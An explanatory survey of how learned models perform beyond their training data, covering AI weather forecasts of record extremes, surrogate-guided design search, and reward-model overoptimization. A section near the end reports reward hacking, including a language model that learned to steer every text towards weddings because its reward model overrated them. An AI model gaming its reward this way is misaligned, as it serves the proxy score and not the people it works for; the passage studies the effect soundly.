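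Hurricane Lee's pressure fell to about 960 hPa in ERA5 in 2023. Almost all 255 forecasts from the Full and Rand versions went below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every noTC forecast showed the storm weakening at first and then strengthening slowly, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. This error of at least 20 hPa at the peak would have led a user to expect a moderate storm. Sun and colleagues stress in a later SIAM News article that the model predicted mild conditions confidently.

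The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the noTC version had some skill for the first day, and then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply. When they began a day after that point, so that the starting state was outside the training range, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulated atmosphere had become unstable and was about to break down.

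The problem was not visible in ordinary scores. The Full, Rand and noTC versions had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. The noTC version also predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the Full version, because a storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. These results show the difference between average and pointwise error in a real system, since the lost accuracy was in the central pressure of a few storms, which contributes almost nothing to a global average.

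### Which examples help

The noTC training set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the model with tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive those storms, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, while at higher latitudes low pressure often occurs with weak wind. The training data therefore included low pressures, but not in combination with the other features of a tropical cyclone.

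Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean helped the model predict them in another. When trained without any from the Western Pacific, it still predicted strengthening for all 13 storms tested there, and for 3 of them it performed about as well as the Full version. This surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs indirectly reveal the location. Overall, the model performed worse than the Full version, possibly because fewer strong storms remained in its training data. The Western Pacific accounts for about half of the cyclones removed from the noTC set and the North Atlantic for only about 9%, so the Western Pacific test removed far more cyclones.

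Sun and colleagues also tested a physical explanation for the failure. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of pressure nearly balances the outward effects of rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The Full and noTC versions violated it about equally, yet the Full version forecast the strong storms far better. The missing training examples therefore explain this difference better than the imbalance does, and enforcing the balance might not repair the noTC version.

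### What withholding shows, and a side effect of the method

When a released weather model misses a new storm, the cause may be the rarity of such storms in its training data, a coarse grid, a training loss that rewards smooth forecasts, or the limits of predictability. A withholding experiment keeps the last three the same and changes only the training examples. The Full and noTC versions have the same architecture, training procedure, test storms and starting states, so the removed samples must account for the systematic difference in their forecasts. The Rand version rules out the smaller training set as the reason.

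Withholding training data is just as useful for explaining a success. An accurate forecast of a record storm could mean that the model learned physics that also holds for stronger storms, or that its training set contained similar storms elsewhere. Training a model without those similar storms separates the two explanations, which a test on new data cannot do because the training set is already fixed. The drawback is that retraining takes a lot of computing. One network took about a week on four specialised chips, so 25 networks needed roughly 700 chip-days.

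The removal rule could exaggerate the failure. Because part of the training scores forecasts two steps ahead, Sun and colleagues removed each sample below 988 hPa together with the two samples before it. Every tropical storm left in the noTC set therefore stays above 988 hPa for at least the next 12 hours. A network trained on these data could learn that storms near 990 hPa stop deepening, which holds in the noTC set but not in the real atmosphere. Some of the stalling near the threshold may come from this selection rather than from an inability to extrapolate. If the network continued the same pattern below the threshold, the selection could also contribute to the predicted weakening of storms that had already passed it. The historical record has no such artificial limit, because it keeps the samples from just before a storm broke a record.

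### Dubai's rainfall and the follow-up study

In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), which *Science Advances* accepted in 2026, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also examined three models' forecasts of a real storm that was unprecedented in its region. In April 2024 the storm brought Dubai 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide. The most in that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the European weather centre's AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted more than 40.

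The paper distinguishes between extrapolation from weaker local storms and "translocation", which is learning from equally strong or stronger storms of the same kind elsewhere. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north. Retraining GraphCast from the start would have needed too much computing, so the researchers continued training the existing model on altered data. They capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres and left the Dubai data unchanged.

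The new forecast for Dubai was lower, at just over 30 millimetres. The model still predicted the wind and pressure pattern correctly, and its global scores over 72 test dates hardly changed. Data from other regions clearly influenced the Dubai forecast, which is good evidence for translocation.

The experiment that capped rainfall at 30 millimetres is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. Unlike removing an example, capping its value teaches the model that a storm of this kind produces 30 millimetres even when the air carries enough moisture for far more. A model that could extrapolate from weaker storms might also have lowered its forecast after learning from such data. Removing the strong storms entirely and training from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a cleaner test.

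GraphCast also underestimated extremes inside its training range. For the five strongest comparable storms in a later test period, each with at least 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 millimetres, although the training data included a storm of the same type with 126. Part of the reason may be that such networks learn large patterns more easily than small ones, so their forecasts smooth out local peaks. The third model, FuXi, forecast a peak of about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead, when the smoothing was less severe. The event was equally rare in both cases, so rarity alone cannot explain the low five-day forecast.

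These results show that the local record is a poor measure of how far an event lies from the training data. Two models forecast the Dubai rainfall well, although it was almost twice the local maximum. The version trained on the noTC set missed Hurricane Lee's pressure, even though it was within that set's global range. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, likewise warns that a record at one location may be unremarkable in a global training set.

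### How far a result on one model carries

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was publicly available for training and took much less computing than newer models. They expect other weather models to have the same limitation, because those models also learn to map one atmospheric state to the next. In their 2024 preprint, they wrote that AI weather models "will fail" on extremes without precedent anywhere in the world, but they changed this to "might fail" in the version published in 2025. The later wording fits the evidence better. The five random starts make it unlikely that one unlucky network produced the result, but all 25 networks share one architecture and training recipe, and the experiment covers only one type of extreme.

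Xu and colleagues found that simpler networks that had failed to extrapolate could succeed after a change in the type of unit, or with one step of the calculation built in. A weather model with a different structure could therefore extrapolate better or worse, and the only way to find out is to repeat the withholding experiment on it. GraphCast's Dubai forecast suggests that a second architecture can also transfer what it learns between regions. The evidence on whether that architecture can extrapolate from weaker storms is less direct, and neither experiment included later probabilistic models.

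Climate emulators are learned models that replace long climate simulations. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, found that an emulator trained on ERA5 produced rainfall and temperatures beyond the range of its training data. But producing such values is easier than giving them the right probability, and they call for more investigation before anyone relies on emulators for this purpose.

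*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests an ocean emulator against a physical model's simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago, a period with no instrument records. The seasonal and regional patterns of heating and wind were different then, but the individual values stayed close to the training range. The emulator reproduced the large-scale climate and the seasonal changes but was less accurate on interactions in the deep ocean. As its training progressed, improvements in common scores such as mean squared error did not guarantee better results in the ancient climate. As with FourCastNet, scores on familiar conditions did not reliably predict performance on new ones, although this test involved a different system and a much milder shift.

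Physical simulations could also supply examples missing from the historical record. Sun and colleagues suggest generating strong storms with a physics-based model and adding them to the training set. A 2026 press release from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, carried by Smart Cities Dive, reports that as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of such events. It does not describe the experiment, so the size of the improvement and the range of storms it covers are unclear. If the result holds up, a few well-chosen examples would improve these forecasts more than years of ordinary weather data, as the bounds for single inputs suggest.

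## Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather agencies and AI developers keep archives of past forecasts, so researchers can test learned models on extremes that occurred after training ended, without retraining anything. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used such archives to study local records worldwide and concluded that the models have a systematic extrapolation problem. Three studies from October 2026 tested newer models, which forecast whole distributions, and got more favourable results, especially for temperature and storm tracks.

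### The case for a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution forecast. HRES simulates the atmosphere from physical equations. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they defined the heat record as the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and they defined cold and wind records in the same way. They checked every cell twice a day in 2020 and found 162,751 new heat records, 32,991 new cold records and 53,345 new wind records.

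Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made), and all three learned models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than every learned model at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The learned models underestimated temperatures during heat records, overestimated them during cold records and underestimated wind speeds during wind records. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. The learned models also forecast too few records, whereas HRES forecast about the right number. The forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern.

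Zhang and colleagues infer that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data. Zhang calls this an "implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. HRES has no such limit, because its equations do not depend on past extremes. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, the November 2026 review, also reports that physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better than learned models. However, its literature search excluded preprints, so it did not cover the three October studies.

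*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, with records from 1979 to 2019. GraphCast's two-day forecasts exceeded the local heat record 3,888 times in 2020, so the ceiling cannot be a hard one. About three-quarters of those forecasts were right according to ERA5. But ERA5 contained 7,754 such records, so GraphCast forecast far too few.

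### Why a perfect forecast falls short of a record

GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather each return a single forecast. When training penalises squared errors, the best single forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that these models and HRES are therefore not directly comparable, and Van Velthoven and colleagues raise a similar objection.

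Suppose that an outcome is the sum of a predictable part and independent noise, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A perfect mean forecast equals the predictable part. Among all cases where the outcome is 3, the predictable part averages 1.5, because the two parts have equal variance and so contribute equally on average. The forecast therefore falls short by an average of half the outcome, which is 1.5 at an outcome of 3 and 2 at an outcome of 4, even though it is perfect and has no upper limit.

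Evaluating forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make bad forecasts look better than good ones. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated outcomes with two-thirds of their variance unpredictable. The best possible forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.64, and adding 2.5 to each forecast raised it to 2.51. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the altered forecasts had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the originals. A forecaster who is evaluated only after disasters can therefore gain by always predicting disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by their outcomes is enough to create this bias.

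Averaging also explains why the learned models forecast too few records. In the example with equal parts, 1.7% of outcomes exceed 3, but the perfect mean forecast exceeds 3 in only 0.13% of cases, about 13 times less often.

It does not explain why HRES was more accurate when records occurred. In the example, an ideal single simulation would equal the predictable part plus noise independent of the noise in the outcome. It would exceed 3 as often as the outcomes do, but because its noise is independent, it would average only 1.5 when the outcome is 3, the same as the mean forecast. Its typical (root-mean-square) error in those cases is 1.94, against 1.66 for the mean forecast. An ideal simulation should therefore be less accurate than an ideal mean forecast on records too.

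Wessel and colleagues attribute the low error of HRES on records to its being a single simulation, which does not shrink towards the average. They found that HRES forecast a higher temperature than the mean of the European centre's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of heat records. In the example, a single simulation would be above the ensemble mean half the time. The higher share suggests that HRES differs systematically from the ensemble, perhaps because HRES used a finer grid.

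The selection effect also depends on how much of the outcome is unpredictable. If a two-day temperature forecast has a typical error of 1°C in a place where temperatures have a standard deviation of 4°C, the unpredictable share of the variance is 1/16. Forecasts for days that turn out 12°C above average would then be only 0.75°C too cool on average. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that selection can produce a shortfall that grows with the record margin, but they do not estimate how much of the observed shortfall selection explains.

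Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for this problem. In the first, they measured precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. They then shifted all the forecasts up or down by varying amounts, which largely undoes the damping from averaging. At any given recall, HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast. In the second, they chose cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate.

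*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reaches a different result by recalibrating every model's single forecasts in the same way before comparing them. After recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record thresholds. If a hard ceiling had limited the forecasts, mild and severe records would have looked alike in them, and recalibration could not have separated the two. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the method recalibrates and tests on the same data, so it may overstate the accuracy a user could achieve on future records.

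### Which dataset counts as the truth

Thermometers do not cover every grid cell, so these tests need a reference dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared the learned models' forecasts with ERA5, the dataset those models were trained on. They compared HRES forecasts with the operational analysis, which combines recent observations with the HRES physical model and provides the starting state of each HRES forecast. Many studies use separate references in this way to avoid penalising a model for differences between the datasets.

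This practice has a side effect for records because the main list of records came from ERA5. Selecting cases from that list fully affected the learned models' errors but only partly affected those of HRES. In the repeat by Van Velthoven and colleagues, HRES had a typical error of 0.87°C on ERA5's heat records when they measured it against the operational analysis, compared with 0.96°C over all weather. When they also used the operational analysis to select the records, the error rose to 1.16°C.

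The table gives the typical errors of each model's two-day forecasts for the places and times where the weather in ERA5 broke a record in 2020. All models were checked against the same reference.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against the analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against the analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
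| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat records, HRES is the worst model against ERA5 and the best against the analysis, although both columns use the same forecasts and the same list of records. The ranking also reverses for cold records and for temperature errors over all weather, so much of the disagreement is unrelated to extremes. For wind, HRES has the smallest error against either reference. The evidence that these learned models do worse than HRES on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature. The wind result still depends on which cases are chosen. Where GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5, at 0.90 m/s compared with 1.11 m/s for HRES.

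Zhang and colleagues also tested the operational version of GraphCast, which its developers had fine-tuned on the analysis for 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. HRES still did better on records when both models were scored against the analysis, so this result is harder to attribute to mismatched references. Van Velthoven and colleagues did not test this version. The analysis may favour HRES because the same physical model helps to produce both the analysis and the HRES forecasts. This advantage would be greatest at short lead times, where HRES had its largest lead.

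### Scores for a whole distribution

An ensemble gives each event a probability, so a test can include the cases where no record occurred and still concentrate on extremes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. The Brier score is proper, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 30%, a forecaster who reports 30% will average 0.21, while one who reports 10% or 50% will average 0.25.

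The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a quantity such as temperature by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It also equals

(average distance from the ensemble members to the observed value) − ½ · (average distance between two members).

The second term keeps the score from penalizing an ensemble for spread that reflects real uncertainty. For a single forecast, that term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

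A threshold-weighted CRPS adds up a forecast's errors only at thresholds beyond a chosen level, such as the local record. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate it with a record of 40°C and a forecast that follows a bell curve centred on 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the weighted score is about 1.45°C. If it reaches only 38°C, the forecast still scores 0.60°C, because it gave a new record a probability of 84%. The score therefore penalises exaggerating the risk, which a test restricted to actual records would not do.

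Researchers usually report skill, the percentage by which a model's average score is lower than that of a reference forecast. A skill of 24% therefore does not mean that the model predicts 24% more records.

### Learned ensembles on heat and cold records

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble forecasting records, because those models learn from the same ERA5 data. In slides from May 2026, they described their tests of such models as ongoing.

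Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 (the operational form of FGN) and the operational form of GenCast on heat in 2022. They compared both with the European centre's 50-member physics ensemble, using the operational analysis as the reference. At a lead time of 72 hours, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill of 24% on heat records and GenCast had 21%. Correcting the physics ensemble statistically, as weather services commonly do, improved its score by 14%, but it remained behind both learned models.

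The probabilities from WeatherNext 2 were also close to the observed frequencies. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as it predicted, but 1.48 times as often as the physics ensemble predicted. A model that could not forecast values beyond the old record would have given new records far too little probability.

Depending on the lead time, between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with between 9% and 17% for WeatherNext 2. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, the physics forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead had no member as hot as the observed temperature, while the learned ensembles, and GenCast in particular, gave substantial probability to temperatures near it.

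These shares are hard to interpret because they count only actual records. A perfect 50-member ensemble would miss about 2% of all outcomes on the high side, but about 19% of the outcomes at 3 in the example with equal predictable and unpredictable parts. An ensemble can also lower its share of misses by predicting too many records. The statistically corrected physics ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records, but it predicted about 1.4 times as many as occurred. The Brier score penalises this overprediction, so it is better evidence for WeatherNext 2 than the share of misses.

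The results here also depended on the reference dataset. In 2022, only about half of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in the operational analysis. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score on records than the two learned ensembles at 72 hours, but a worse one at 84 hours. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. On station records, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill of 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, which supports the result obtained with the operational analysis. But for each learned ensemble, about half of the station records were still hotter than every member's forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. This may be partly because forecasts for grid cells more than 20 kilometres across smooth out local peaks.

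Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether this advantage lasts as records fall by larger margins, using four learned ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They measured each margin in units of the local year-to-year standard deviation of the monthly extreme, and used ERA5 as the main reference. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the four models' skill on the weighted CRPS ranged from 18% to 34% at the old record and from 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it.

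This growing skill is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems. Only 28 of the 5,129 heat records in the sample beat the old record by more than two standard deviations, and several of those may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble predicted such extreme heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so much of the learned models' gain came from avoiding false alarms. Some of the physics ensemble's false alarms may reflect a difference between its climate and that of ERA5, which supplied the thresholds. On the 28 extreme records, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's.

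Fewer false alarms help anyone deciding whether to issue a warning, but they do not show that a model can predict the size of an unprecedented event. The cold records are better evidence of that ability. On the 203 cases at two standard deviations beyond the old record, all four learned ensembles had better weighted scores than the physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2 averaged 0.38°C, about half the physics ensemble's 0.74°C.

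### Wind and tropical cyclones

The learned ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of the four improved on the physics ensemble's weighted score at the old record by 16% to 19%, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better than the physics ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse. At that lead time and threshold, WeatherNext 2 predicted record winds 5.3 times as often as they occurred. A ceiling on its forecasts would have made it predict them too rarely, so some other weakness must explain the excess.

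In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For the 2025 season, they compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast with the physics ensemble. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a smooth probability map and scored it by its density at the storm's observed position. WeatherNext 2 scored higher than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data. The score leaves out ensemble members in which the storm never appears, but WeatherNext 2 also had fewer of those. On average, the storm appeared in 79% of its members and 66% of the physics ensemble's.

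Both learned ensembles forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, whereas the physics ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the analysis on average. Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind in each member before averaging across members, so averaging over possible futures cannot explain the weak peaks. Selecting storms that became strong would make even a well-calibrated forecast look somewhat weak, but the physics ensemble was tested on the same storms.

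The training data are a more likely explanation. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and developers trained both learned models on ERA5 before fine-tuning them on the operational analysis. The models' wind and pressure distributions remained closer to ERA5 than to the analysis. If a violent storm appears as a moderate one in the training data, a model can reproduce the data accurately and still be wrong about the real storm, even without extrapolating. Chalumeau and colleagues regard this as a possible influence rather than a demonstrated cause. The learned models did capture how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between the strongest wind and the lowest pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.88 in the analysis.

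These storms were rare but not necessarily unprecedented. Unlike the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones, both models had many such storms in their training data. The study is therefore evidence about regions with few training examples rather than none.

### What a local record tests

Local records are common even in a stable climate. If years are independent, a new year in such a climate has a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding the highest of the previous 39 values. The study by Zhang and colleagues covers 244,450 land cells and 12 calendar months, so about 73,000 combinations of cell and month would set a new heat record each year without global warming.

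As with Dubai's rainfall, a temperature that breaks the record in London may be normal in Seville, and a global model trains on data from both places. Zhang and colleagues treat the temperature in each grid cell as a separate variable, so they count any value outside that cell's training range as extrapolation. By that definition, a record also lies outside the convex hull of the training data, but so does almost every new input in high dimensions.

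The bounds for single inputs concern the condition, which for a weather model is the state of the atmosphere at the start of the forecast. A record is a property of the outcome. For the laboratory's instrument, the outcome X is above 3 in fewer than 1 in 700 training pairs. Yet when X is 3, the reading falls below 2.8 in 42% of cases, which puts it within the range that contains 95% of the training readings. In those cases the model only has to give a rare outcome the right probability, without extrapolating to an unfamiliar condition.

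The same can be true of a heat record five days ahead, if the forecast starts from an ordinary atmospheric state. The distinction becomes less sharp as the forecast proceeds, because the model's output becomes part of its next input. By the last few steps, the input may itself be close to a record. An unusual combination of winds and moisture can also be far from all the training data without breaking any record. None of the four studies measured how far the starting states were from those in the training data, so their results provide good evidence of how accurate the forecasts were but little evidence about whether a forecast had lost its guarantee.

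### Training cut-offs and test years

A value beyond the historical record may still be within a model's training range if the training data extend to a later year than the record. Zhang and colleagues used records up to 2017, but the version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was trained on data through 2019. Its training data may therefore include temperatures from 2018 or 2019 that match some of the 2020 "records" at the same places. This would make the test easier for GraphCast, so its poor result is stronger evidence that it forecasts record-breaking weather poorly.

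The same mismatch weakens a favourable result from Wessel and colleagues. Their records also end in 2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a version trained on data through 2021. If Wessel and colleagues used that version, its training data included up to four years of local extremes missing from the historical record. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this by using records through 2021, and WeatherNext 2 still beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold. GenCast-mini, whose training data end in 2018, also beat it.

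The choice of test years is a more serious limit. Zhang and colleagues tested on 2018 and 2020, which had different phases of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Wessel and colleagues tested their main ensembles only on 2022, as did Van Velthoven and colleagues. That year was the third in a row of La Niña, the cool phase, and had few heat records near the equator. These two studies also both include WeatherNext 2 and the same physics ensemble, so their agreement on heat is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

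The physics ensemble has also improved since then. In June 2023 the European centre halved the ensemble's grid spacing, which had been about 18 kilometres in 2022. Chalumeau and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 with this finer version for the 2025 season, and WeatherNext 2 still predicted the tracks better. None of these studies has made that comparison for heat records.

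## Experiments in which a search procedure chooses the inputs

In design problems, unlike in weather forecasting, a model's errors often affect which inputs it is given. When an engineer searches a surrogate model for the molecule or protein with the highest predicted value, the search favours candidates whose predictions are too high. It can therefore select a bad candidate even if the surrogate is accurate on average.

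### How a search selects errors

Suppose that a surrogate's score for each candidate is the true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true value is then

score · var(true)/(var(true) + var(error)),

where var is the variance. If true values and errors have equal spreads, the expected true value is half the score. If the errors have three times the standard deviation, their variance is nine times larger and the expected true value is a tenth of the score. The same arithmetic made perfect weather forecasts fall short of records, except that there the selection was by outcome and here it is by prediction.

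Searching more candidates makes the error in the highest score larger. If all candidates are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 scores is too high by 3.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest of a million by 4.9. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that this excess grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. They also show that a surrogate with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can give its highest score to the worst candidate, since one large error hardly affects R².

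Under the formula, a higher score still means a higher true value on average, so searching harder never makes the result worse. This can change if some candidates have larger errors than others, as is likely where data are sparse. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 99% of candidates that resemble the training data and 3 for the other 1%. Overall, the scores still correlate well with the true values, with a coefficient of 0.86.

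| Score | Share of candidates at this score that are unfamiliar | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 7.7% | 2.24 |
| 4 | 49% | 1.82 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.65 |

A search that stops at a score of 3 does much better than one that continues to 5. The surrogate's scores for unfamiliar candidates are too low as often as they are too high, but the search selects only the candidates scored too high.

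### Designs from a fixed dataset

In offline model-based optimization, a designer has a fixed set of past designs with measured results and must propose better ones without further measurements. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) assembles eight such tasks, including the design of DNA sequences, superconductors and simulated robots. Its simplest method trains a neural network to predict a design's value, then takes the 128 best designs in the data and changes each in 200 small steps that raise the prediction.

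This plain search sometimes worked well. In a task to find DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein, the best of its 128 proposals scored 0.977, compared with 0.439 for the best sequence in the data. The dataset contained about half of all possible sequences, so few proposals could be far from it. In a task to shape Ant, a four-legged robot with 60 adjustable dimensions, the best proposal scored 0.293, lower than the 0.565 for the best design in the data.

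Staying very close to the data is not a solution either, because a better design usually has to differ from the known ones. A search can improve on the known designs when a design's value is the sum of contributions from its parts, because the dataset may contain the best choice for each part but no design that combines them.

The result also depends on how many proposals a designer can test. When the task was to set the 5,126 weights of a robot controller called Hopper, the best of the 128 proposals scored 1.035, slightly above the best in the data, but the median proposal scored 0.092. A designer who could test only one proposal would probably have got a very poor controller.

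In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) used eight models trained on nearly all variants of a small antibody-binding protein with one or two mutations. They used each model to design 41 variants at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 mutations, and tested the designs in the laboratory. At 5 and 10 mutations, nearly all the designs from a linear model and a simple fully connected network bound better than the natural protein. The success rate fell sharply beyond 10 mutations. The most distant design that still worked had 20 mutations and bound much more weakly than the natural protein.

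Accuracy on existing data predicted design performance poorly. On a separate set of variants with up to four mutations, the linear model made the least accurate predictions, and a graph network was best at identifying the strongest four-mutation variants. Yet the linear model designed better binders than the graph network. Some of the graph network's designs with 40 or more mutations still folded but could no longer bind.

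### Language models and their reward models

A reward model is a surrogate for human judgement, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. It scores new responses, and developers use the scores to improve a language model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case in which a reward model gave very high scores to descriptions of wedding parties. The language model trained against it learned to steer every text towards a wedding.

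Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons between responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n responses and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to raise the score.

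With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models, a measure of how far the optimisation has moved. The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They point out that independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would then always rise with the smaller model's score. The example with 1% unfamiliar candidates shows one way that a fall can occur.

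Later work found similar patterns in other training methods, including direct alignment, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 preferred these models' responses to those in the dataset. One suspected cause of the decline in this rate was that training rewarded longer responses, but correcting for length did not remove the decline. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that the problem persists across reinforcement learning, direct alignment and selection among finished responses.

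Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reward model reached with n up to 8,192. This score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

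Both experiments with gold models measure how well one model imitates another. They give precise curves because the gold score is available for every response, but human judges might score responses differently from the gold model, especially unusual ones. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar candidates

In the example with 1% unfamiliar candidates, the designer could correct each score using the formula for expected true value, which multiplies familiar candidates' scores by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones' by 0.1. An unfamiliar candidate with a score of 5 drops to 0.5, while a familiar one with a score of 3 drops to 2.4 and correctly ranks higher. Aouad and colleagues prove a general version for their theoretical model, in which the search's choice is on average as good as its score if each score equals the expected quality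 given the labels. But this correction requires the size of the error for each candidate, which is hardest to estimate where data are sparse.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, lower a network's predictions for the designs a search would reach, without estimating the network's errors. During training, their method changes known designs in 50 small steps that raise the prediction, as a search would. A penalty then lowers the predictions for the resulting designs and raises them for the originals. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions. They prove that, under assumptions about the network, a large enough penalty makes the predictions for designs the search reaches no higher on average than the true values.

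The table gives the median score of 128 proposals, averaged over eight runs. The last two columns are for searches that use five networks and score each design by their lowest or average prediction.

| Task | Best in the data | Plain search | Conservative model | Lowest of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 | 0.185 | 0.187 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 | 0.746 | 0.748 |
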